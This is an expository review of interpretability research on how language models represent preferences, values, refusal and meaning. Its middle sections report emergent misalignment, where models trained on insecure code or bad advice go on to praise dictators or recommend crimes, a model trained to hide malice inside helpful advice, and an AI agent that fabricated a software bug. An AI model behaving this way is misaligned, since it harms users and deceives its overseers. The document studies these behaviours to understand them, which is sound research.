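### Preference or compliance?

Under the evil persona, Gemma's preferences are the ones the prompt describes, so the preference vector might encode what fits the prompt rather than what the model itself prefers.

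Gilg and colleagues offer several arguments against this. One is that they fitted the vector without any persona prompt. Another is that steering could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, whereas a vector that strengthened obedience to the prompt should have made it choose the harmful task every time. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers added the vector to one task's tokens. If the vector represented "this task suits the role", adding it to a harmless task could mislead the evil persona into choosing it.

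The better evidence comes from cases where no prompt determines the choice. The researchers told the models that they loved mathematics but hated cheese, or the reverse, and then offered them mathematics problems about cheese. Changes in the probe's scores still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the models' choices. The approach also worked on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were trained to be, for example, sarcastic or remorseful, and so needed no persona prompt. A probe fitted on the original Llama predicted the preferences of all these versions better than the original model's utilities did.

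These results make simple obedience an unlikely explanation, but the vector could represent how well a task suits the character the model is playing. It would still be an evaluative representation, because the character is part of the model's current context. Similarly, an actor playing Iago can pick out the most cruel option without wanting anyone to suffer. Gilg and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything about its choices, or that it has a single set of preferences underlying its characters.

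The characters share some preference information. When the researchers applied the probe for Gemma's default assistant to activations from its evil persona, the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. If the probe only predicted what the assistant would choose, that correlation should have been about −0.146, which is the correlation between the two characters' utilities. A correlation of +0.243 is still weak, so one vector captures only part of what the evil persona prefers.

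### Spontaneous and prompted values

Compliance also appears to have its own direction. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values models express spontaneously with those they express when told to. They collected replies to more than 26,000 real user questions, with and without instructions such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed one of Schwartz's ten basic values. For each value, the researchers then subtracted average activations to get an *intrinsic* vector from the spontaneous replies and a *prompted* vector from the instructed ones.

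The two vectors for a value pointed in partly similar directions. To test the parts that differed, Han and colleagues removed from each vector its component along the other, then steered with what remained. The table shows how much steering raised a value's average score in Qwen2.5 7B, across ten values and five languages:

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
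|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vectors kept nearly three quarters of their effect on the questionnaire without the overlap, while the intrinsic vectors kept about a quarter. Han and colleagues infer that prompting adds information that the intrinsic vectors lack. In free answers, though, both kinds kept about half, so part of the prompted vectors' advantage may be specific to questionnaires.

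The intrinsic and prompted vectors seem to share most of what distinguishes one value from another. Their shared components formed a rough version of Schwartz's circle, while the differences between the two sets of vectors did not. The parts specific to the intrinsic vectors made the models' wording more varied.

The differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors were similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering along their average direction also made the models follow some instructions unrelated to values, such as using a particular grammatical gender in a translation. Steering didn't help with tasks that seemed too difficult for the models, such as strict formatting. A model prompted to express tradition may therefore be using both a representation of tradition and a general tendency to comply.

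"Intrinsic" may be too strong a word for the spontaneous vectors. Questions that elicit traditional answers are likely to be about weddings and holidays, so the vectors may partly encode those subjects. Some of the neurons specific to the intrinsic vectors for achievement responded to mentions of personal projects and setbacks. A vector that encodes subject matter could make a model write naturally about achievement even if the model had no preference for it.

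### Judging harm and refusing

Refusing a request usually depends on judging it harmful, but the two are different. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room because it reacts to the word "kill". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which the response did not match the judgement, in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

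Activations at the last token of the user's request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. Activations at the last token before the reply mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Because the researchers computed the two directions at different token positions, this low similarity alone is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are encoded separately.

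They also asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. A model that judged a harmless request to be harmful should answer "Certainly", even though models normally refuse with words like "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

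This is good evidence that the models use the two directions for different operations, judging a request and producing a refusal. Still, the judgement can influence the refusal, because adding the harmfulness direction also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues describe the refusal direction as mostly a surface-level signal. It may represent little more than a tendency to say no, so it is not a good candidate for a general representation of what a model disfavours.

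### How narrow training spreads

Training a language model to behave badly in one way can make it behave badly in others, which suggests that it does not encode each kind of bad behaviour separately. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their experiment. They trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. The models gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a longer list of 48. The effect mostly disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

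*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in several fields instead of insecure code, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. In one model trained on insecure code, only 200 harmless examples were needed to fully suppress the effect.

The overlap that Cho and colleagues found between kinds of value might explain the spread, though they have not tested this. A shared direction for "bad" could connect insecure code to bad medical advice and to crime. But it made a difference whether the code was for a security course, so the model must be sensitive to why someone is writing the code as well as to what the code is like.

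Other researchers therefore favour an explanation based on personas. Someone who secretly gives people insecure code is probably also untrustworthy in other ways. A model that has learned to predict many kinds of writer could fit the training examples by representing its replies as written by such a person. This would affect its answers on every subject.

Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four subject areas, including code and sport, and found a four-dimensional subspace for each. The subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for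 random subspaces.

Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice. This normally led to misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time, but removing the subspace from the activations throughout training reduced the rate to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

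These interventions are strong evidence that the subspace contributes to the spread, but removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason the misalignment did not spread. The contrast with the security course also did not appear in this model's answers. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of them were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the security-course version.

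*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training causes misalignment by eroding the good behaviour a model acquired in post-training. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also found this misalignment in "helpful-only" models, which developers train to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of a trained habit of refusing can't explain it there. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured both possibilities in Qwen2.5 models and found that misalignment was associated with a stronger persona direction, not with a general drift back towards the base model. This held for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but training all the weights moved the activations away from the persona direction. The explanation may therefore depend on the training method.

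### One direction for bad behaviour?

Misalignment spreads more to some topics than to others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a version of OLMo 3 7B trained on wrong career advice. The model gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, and less often to questions about its own worldview or everyday relationships. If training had simply reversed one signal for good and bad, misalignment might have spread equally to all these topics.

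The internal changes are mixed too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four models before and after harmful training. Only 7 to 27 per cent of the features changed. Most of those with the largest changes had no obvious connection with values and concerned things like the structure of a conversation, but features for refusal, empathetic language and responding to a crisis became weaker.

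Some evidence also suggests a shared operation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, each trained on a different kind of harmful data. Three of the five most influential attention heads were in the same places in all three versions, and their activations could partly replace each other. Since all three began as the same model, some of this agreement may reflect what those heads already did before the harmful training.

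It is less clear whether harmful training changes what a model's preference vector responds to or replaces the vector. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 122B to behave like a sadist, partly on the bad medical and financial advice that researchers use to produce emergent misalignment. The original model's preference probe no longer predicted the new model's utilities (correlation −0.10). A probe fitted on the new model did (0.71), so the new model's preferences were still readable, but along a different direction.

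Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite result. Researchers trained a version of it to hide malice in apparently helpful advice, and that version's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's. Yet the predictions of the original model's probe correlated with the malicious version's utilities at +0.25. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to fit the preferences of different characters into a shared subspace, while larger ones can keep them separate. But the Qwen and Llama models also differ in architecture and in how researchers trained them to be malicious, so size may not be the reason.

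## Do different kinds of meaning use different parts of the network?

One activation vector can contain directions for truth, preference and refusal, so finding that two of these directions differ doesn't show that a model handles the two kinds of meaning in different places. If it used different places, we would expect some division among its components. For example, grammar might depend on certain layers or attention heads, and values on others. Researchers have found partial divisions between grammar and meaning, and between a task and the idea behind it, but they have also found shared spaces that models use for very different kinds of input.

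### Subtracting grammar and meaning

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried to separate the grammar of a sentence from its meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-weight model. They started with about 2,000 short English sentences, such as "We must carefully observe the rules". For each one, they collected sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "We can barely see the stars". They also collected translations into six languages, which keep the meaning but change the words and often the grammar.

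The method relies on averaging. Suppose the first number in an activation vector encodes grammar, the other two encode meaning, and the original sentence is (4, 3, 1). Three sentences with the same grammar might be (4, 2, −1), (4, −1, 3) and (4, −1, −2), which average to (4, 0, 0) because their meanings cancel out. Three translations of the original might be (2, 3, 1), (−3, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 1), which average to (0, 3, 1). Removing the original's component along the grammar average leaves only the meaning, (0, 3, 1), and removing its component along the meaning average leaves only the grammar, (4, 0, 0).

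In the middle layers, the two averages together accounted for at most about 40 per cent of the squared length of the sentence vectors, so real activations don't divide so neatly.

Acevedo and colleagues measured how much grammar the vectors contained by checking whether the original sentences and their grammatical twins had matching nearest neighbours. For example, if sentence 1 is closest to sentence 7, the two sets agree when the twin of sentence 1 is also closest to the twin of sentence 7. Twins share only their grammar, so grammar must explain the agreement. The score runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. Using English paraphrases instead of twins gives a score for meaning.

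The grammar score was above 0.7 in every layer. The meaning score was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and didn't clearly drop until the last layer. Grammar and meaning therefore vary differently across the layers, but they aren't in separate layers, because the middle ones contain plenty of both.

Removing the meaning average lowered the meaning score and left the grammar score largely intact. The researchers also ran two simpler tests. In one, a linear probe had to identify a sentence's grammatical pattern. In the other, the sentence's paraphrase had to be among the three closest to it:

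| What the researchers removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The grammar average | 10% | 90% |
| The meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| Another pattern's grammar average | 81% | 85% |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 85% | 83% |

The two methods give conflicting results on whether meaning depends on grammar. Removing the grammar average made paraphrases slightly easier to find, but it also lowered the neighbour score for meaning. Paraphrases may have become easier to find because they usually differ from the original in grammar, so removing grammar brings the two closer together. The neighbour score may have fallen because some paraphrases keep part of the original's grammar, which the score would have included from the start. The percentages in the table come from the best layer in each condition, which could hide damage in other layers.

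Acevedo and colleagues consider the results compatible with the theory that syntax is an autonomous part of language. However, a sequence of parts of speech captures little of syntax. "Ann lied to Pete" and "Pete lied to Ann" have the same sequence, so they would have the same grammar average. Whatever distinguishes them must be in the meaning average or in the large remainder that neither average captures. The researchers did not intervene while the model was generating text, so their evidence is about how the model encodes information, not about the operations that use it.

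### The idea of an antonym and the task of giving one

Given the examples "hot → cold, big → small", a language model can usually give the opposite of the next word. Eric Todd and colleagues found that a single vector, called a *function vector*, can represent such a task. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the model's activations while it processes a prompt that contains only "fast:" can make it answer "slow".

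A vector that makes a model produce antonyms might represent the idea of an antonym or only what to do next. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this in two Llama 3.1 models by presenting the same relation in English, in French and as a multiple-choice question.

Researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads that make up the function vectors. They mismatched the word pairs in a prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small"), replaced one head's activation at a time with its activation from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In the larger model, the function vector is the sum of the outputs of the 100 most influential heads. Function vectors for English and French antonyms resembled each other, but those for multiple-choice questions formed a separate group, whether the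 question was about antonyms or about categories such as furniture. Function vectors therefore seem to encode the kind of answer required, a letter or a word, at least as strongly as the relation.

To find heads that encode the relation itself, the researchers looked for those whose outputs were more alike for prompts about the same concept than for prompts about different ones. They summed the outputs of the top three heads to get a *concept vector*. These heads were in the early to middle layers. Concept vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Many heads that scored well on this test had little influence in the patching test. When the researchers repeated the patching with all three question formats, 89 per cent of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

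Heads chosen for their consistency are likely to have a consistent sum, so steering is better evidence that the model uses them. The researchers wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations ("indoor → outdoor, noise → bruit, export →"). Adding the concept vector made an antonym more probable. Concept vectors worked better than function vectors when both came from French prompts, but worse when both came from English prompts. Neither kind worked well when it came from multiple-choice prompts.

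When the prompt contained no examples, the larger model produced antonyms 58 per cent of the time with the function vector but only 2 per cent with the concept vector. The model also sometimes gave a wrong answer even though its concept vector was correct. Recognising a relation and applying it therefore seem to depend largely on different attention heads. This distinction is similar to the one between a value concept and a preference, although Opiełka and colleagues did not test any values.

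They found no such vector for "previous" and "next". Some of their questions used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday" and "a → b". Others asked for the nearest item before or after a star placed among scattered letters or words. No head scored above 0.16 for encoding the shared idea, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for relations such as antonym. The vectors mostly grouped by the type of list, or by whether the items were words or letters.

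The larger model still got 98 per cent of the list questions and 62 per cent of the star questions right, so it must have used other strategies. Opiełka and colleagues suspect that it relies on memorised sequences. On puzzles that required the next letter of the alphabet, it was right 35 per cent of the time with the normal alphabet, 10 per cent with a slightly shuffled one and never with a heavily shuffled one. This fits their explanation, but they searched only for linear representations of "next", and the model could have a nonlinear one.

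### Selective units and the human brain

The human brain has clearer divisions than language models do. Evelina Fedorenko and other neuroscientists have identified language areas that respond strongly to sentences but weakly to arithmetic or logic puzzles. Some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess. Solving difficult problems and working out what other people believe depend on other networks.

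In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the neuroscientists' method to look for similar units in language models. They compared each unit's activity on sentences with its activity on strings of made-up words and selected the units with the largest difference. Disabling these units impaired the models' language far more than disabling random ones. In some models but not others, the researchers also found units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other minds.

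These results don't show that concepts and propositions have separate units. A sentence contains concepts, grammar and a claim, and a string of made-up words contains none of them, so a unit that responds more strongly to sentences could be responding to any of the three. Language is also harder to separate from thought in a language model than in a person, because the model receives every problem and gives every answer as text. Disabling its language units could lower its score on a reasoning test even if its reasoning were undamaged.

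### A shared space for languages, code and images

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models map inputs with the same meaning to nearby points, even if one is in English and the other in Chinese or computer code. The name comes from a theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from vision, hearing and other senses.

To test this for languages, they gave four models 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, the activations for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for mismatched sentences. This fits the results for DeepSeek-V3, where averages over translations also captured the most meaning in the middle layers.

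They also used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final decoding step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which words that activation most resembles. Llama 3 was trained mostly on English. When it was given Chinese text, its activations from layer 17 until just before the end of the network resembled the English translation of the next word more than the Chinese word itself. Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern. So the shared space seems to be organised around whichever language dominates the training text.

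The results for code were similar. After a comma in a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", the representations in Llama 2's middle layers were closer to the word "and" than to the number that comes next. Models that also handle images represented a picture more like its own caption than like an unrelated one, though the effect was smaller than for translations.

Interventions showed that models use this space. In Python, range(5) gives only the end of a count, which starts at zero by default, while range(0, 5) also gives the start. The researchers took the output vectors for the words "start" and "end" and added the difference between them to Llama 2's activations. The model then added a starting number to up to 67 per cent of the calls that had only an end. In another experiment, they showed a model an image with two colours and replaced the activations for one colour with a vector for the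 name of a third. When they did this at the best layer, the model correctly named both the new colour and the unchanged one more than 80 per cent of the time.

The one intervention that involved evaluation had much weaker effects. Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3 with the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad" while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. Steering towards "Good" raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159 in Spanish and from 0.178 to 0.179 in Chinese. Both increases are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.03, although Wu and colleagues call this cross-lingual steering consistently successful. Steering with the Chinese words for "good" and "bad" lowered the Chinese score to 0.153 instead of raising it.

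The hub is good evidence that the same content can have the same vehicle and format across several kinds of input, but weaker evidence about whether different kinds of content share a vehicle and format. A model could map "lying is wrong" and its Chinese translation to the same point and still handle the concept of lying, the claim that Ann lied, and a preference for honesty in quite different ways.

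### A workspace for words the model could use

Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing happens in specialised circuits, and that a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. That information is what a person can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's model Claude.

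They first looked for representations that the model could put into words. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second, and E averages this over positions and 1,000 texts. Combining J_ℓ with the stored output vectors gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for example, is the change that on average does most to make the model say "spider", now or later.

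Usually only about 25 of these directions were active at once, and they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The *J-space* is the researchers' name for the set of activations that a few of these directions can produce. Its contents were meaningful from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Features outside it were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping.

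The researchers chose these directions for their effect on what Claude reports, but it was less predictable that they would also affect its reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 questions. Swapping "France" for "China" also changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several operations could use the same direction. Across 16 operations, including some on animals, months and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases.

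In a further test, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken step without using J_ℓ, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part, which carried most of the variation. When they held the J-space fixed, swapping the outside part changed the answer only 6 per cent of the time.

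Only some tasks depended on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, across most of the workspace layers, barely affected judgements of sentiment or grammar, but accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

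Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. They admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, so testing it requires an independent way to identify automatic tasks.

Value concepts can enter this space and affect behaviour. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" by reflecting on ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug. A score for how dishonestly it reported the agent's work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active. Removing 176 of these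 directions from the trained model raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removal reversed only part of the improvement. This is good evidence that training can make behaviour depend on value concepts. It doesn't show that a model's preferences ordinarily depend on them, since removing the same directions from the original model had no effect on the first test.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern theory of the workspace, compared it with these results at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues see many parallels but also a difference in what implements the workspace. Their theory predicts special neurons with long connections, concentrated in the prefrontal cortex and related areas. The J-space has no units of its own, because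 its directions use the same units as everything else. Gurnee and colleagues also did not show that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules, as the theory says it does in the brain.

### Can a shared space have specialised parts?

A model can have specialised components that read from and write to a common space. The J-space seems to need such components. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best at copying J-space contents from one position to another. In one experiment, they inserted a concept into the activations and asked Claude what it noticed. Disabling these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent. In ordinary text, disabling them changed the most probable next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

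The evidence for separation is compatible with this arrangement. Grammar and meaning can have separate directions in the same middle layers that contain the semantic hub, and the heads that detect antonyms can write to the same residual stream as the heads that trigger the task. The evidence would conflict only with the claim that all content must pass through the shared space, and the Spanish passage is a counterexample to that claim.

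Propositions are the largest gap in this research. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list of active words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts fit together. The attention heads and tags that track roles might supply the missing structure, but nobody has tested whether they use the J-space.

None of these studies compared concepts, propositions and values directly. The closest is a small experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on truth and preference. They made Claude begin an answer with either an option it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap at the expense of animal welfare, or a factual error, such as the wrong capital city. Words such as "false" and "despite" became active in both cases. "BUT" was much stronger after the rejected option than after the error, and it was also stronger than in the base model. Claude usually corrected the factual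 errors or stopped, but it defended the rejected options in 88 per cent of cases. The overlap in words suggests that mistakes and unwanted choices share part of a signal for conflict. To find out whether they also share a mechanism, researchers would have to disable the components behind one response and check whether the other still occurs.

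## Can predicting text teach what words and sentences mean?

Researchers have found that language models contain directions for truth and tags that record who lives where. A sceptic could accept these findings and still deny that the models represent anything outside language. A model trained only on text might have a vector for "Bangkok" that records how people use the word and nothing about the city.

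Researchers disagree about whether predicting text gives a model enough training signal to learn meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only to predict text could not learn meaning, because the text contains only form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they define form as the observable marks of language, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them.

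Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. They expected the octopus to fail when someone asks for something new, such as instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has never seen a coconut.

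Language models now give plausible answers to questions like this. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore retells the story with an octopus that might never make a mistake. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only to the castaways. The argument no longer rests on a prediction about how a model will behave, so good answers can't refute it.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

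Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the argument assumes words get their meaning from the objects they refer to. But "justice" has no object to point at, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine is possible. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on a particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

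The *conceptual role* theory holds that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people can think about these quantities even though they can't say what the words ultimately refer to in physics.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn such relations from text because people's concepts helped produce the text. Similarly, physicists could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused those movements. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, since it couldn't pick one out on a beach. But people's concept of water had meaning before they knew water was H₂O, and learning its composition enriched that concept.

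The theory is mostly about concepts, but it could extend to propositions because sentences are also related to each other, for example by entailment. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a model of how sentences relate might capture how thoughts relate.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and something has to determine which of them is about our world. Some evidence suggests that language models learn relations that fit the world. GPT-3 could produce good numerical codes for colour names after being given a few other names with their codes. An octopus with a similar talent might need to see only a few objects to work out what many of its words stood for. But a matching structure isn't enough for reference, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

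### What would connect a vector to the world?

The *vector grounding problem* is whether a model's vectors can be about things in the world without a human interpreter to give them that meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of link that researchers call grounding:

- *Referential* grounding links a representation to the thing it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding links it to representations of sights, sounds and movements.
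- *Relational* grounding links it to other words or concepts.
- *Communicative* grounding links it to what speakers in a conversation have agreed they mean.
- *Epistemic* grounding links it to a store of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding link one representation to another without explaining what the second one is about.

To show that sense data aren't enough, they imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings learns to predict the next few seconds. It would link the word "coconut" to many sights and tastes, but it would have had no more direct contact with coconuts than a language model has. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but this is a difference of degree.

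In their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. The second condition is needed to explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake, because nothing selected smoke to indicate fire.

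Text-trained models could meet the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) make a similar argument about words. If a word refers because of its history of use, a model that learned the word from people may inherit the reference, even if it has no access to that history.

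For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. When developers reward a model for accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model describe the world correctly. If the model then gives a false answer, those states have failed to perform their function. In a 2026 summary of the published paper, they add more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in some domains. For example, a network trained to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the board because this improves its predictions.

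A weakness of the argument from post-training is that people usually reward what they believe is accurate, so if they share a misconception, training favours it too. The function of the resulting states might then be to match people's beliefs instead of the facts. The same difficulty arises in interpreting truth directions.

The conditions may also be too easy to meet. A reader of the summary, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune an ordinary industrial controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents something, because they don't claim that representation requires a mind or understanding. But then showing that a model's vectors refer would establish much less than Bender and Koller asked for. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant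 kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

This account covers both concepts and propositions, since accuracy is a property of whole answers. But rewarding a true answer about uranium doesn't determine which internal state represents uranium and which represents the claim.

### What a learner can infer from assertions

Bender and Koller similarly argued that source code alone contains no information about what a program will output. But programmers also write tests, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which they usually expect to pass. Ordinary sentences can provide similar evidence. For example, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" implies that two descriptions refer to the same animal.

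Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could infer from such assertions. They gave an imaginary learner more help than any text could, by letting it choose any two expressions and any context and always find out whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner has to use a finite number of these checks to build representations of expressions that show when two expressions are equal.

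They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner lists all possible expressions in a fixed order, shortest first, and represents each expression by the first one on the list that equals it. It represents both "2+6" and "5+3" as "8", so it can tell they are equal without knowing what a number is.

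The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context, as with variables in code or pronouns in English. For example, a family of languages might differ only in the value of a secret number, which may be infinite. The learner has to determine whether "n is less than the secret number" is true for every n. If it checks values up to 1,000 and the statement is true each time, the secret number could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, which would make the statement false when n is 1,001. However many values the learner checks, a large enough finite secret number would give the same results as an infinite one.

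This proof sets a very high standard, because the learner must be right about every n, however large. If n could not exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen checks would be enough, each halving the remaining range. With no limit on n, a person who could make only a finite number of comparisons would also fail, so the difficulty isn't specific to text. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be at least as hard as code.

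The result applies to words and sentences whose value depends only on the surrounding text. It doesn't cover how the truth of "Ann lied to Pete" depends on what Ann did.

### Reading entailment from probabilities

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022), a later paper, includes the state of the world and treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If John could have zero to three cats, the proposition "John has at least two cats" is the set of worlds where he has two or three. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every world where the first is.

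They first assume that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose there are only two sentences, "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". Half the speakers believe that he has exactly one cat, so they can say only "John has a cat". The other half believe that he has two, so they say each sentence half the time. The probabilities of the next sentence are then:

| Previous sentence | Next: "John has a cat" | Next: "John has two cats" |
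|---|---|---|
| "John has two cats" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "John has a cat" | 5/6 | 1/6 |

After "John has two cats", the sentence "John has a cat" is exactly as likely as a repetition, because anyone who believes that John has two cats also believes that he has a cat. After "John has a cat", a repetition is more likely than "John has two cats", because some of the speakers don't believe that he has two. Merrill and colleagues prove that a second sentence is as likely as a repetition of the first if and only if the first entails the second. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain information about which sentences entail which, even though it had only been trained to predict text.

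Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The paper's more realistic speakers try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought people do in conversation. The probability that such a speaker produces a text z in world w is

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

where I is how much the text tells the listener about the world, c is the cost of saying it, and α is how much the speaker cares about being informative. The test for whether x entails y becomes

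p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares saying y with stopping. If someone has just said "John has two cats", adding "John has a cat" is as pointless as saying "John has a cat" twice. So if speakers are 100 times more likely to stop than to say it twice, they should also be 100 times more likely to stop than to add it after "John has two cats".

The proof assumes that listeners absorb everything they hear, so speakers gain nothing from redundancy. Real speakers repeat themselves, partly in case someone misunderstood. The test also depends on the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row, which happens so rarely that training does little to make a language model's estimate of it accurate. Merrill and colleagues calculated that testing four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly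 as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many.

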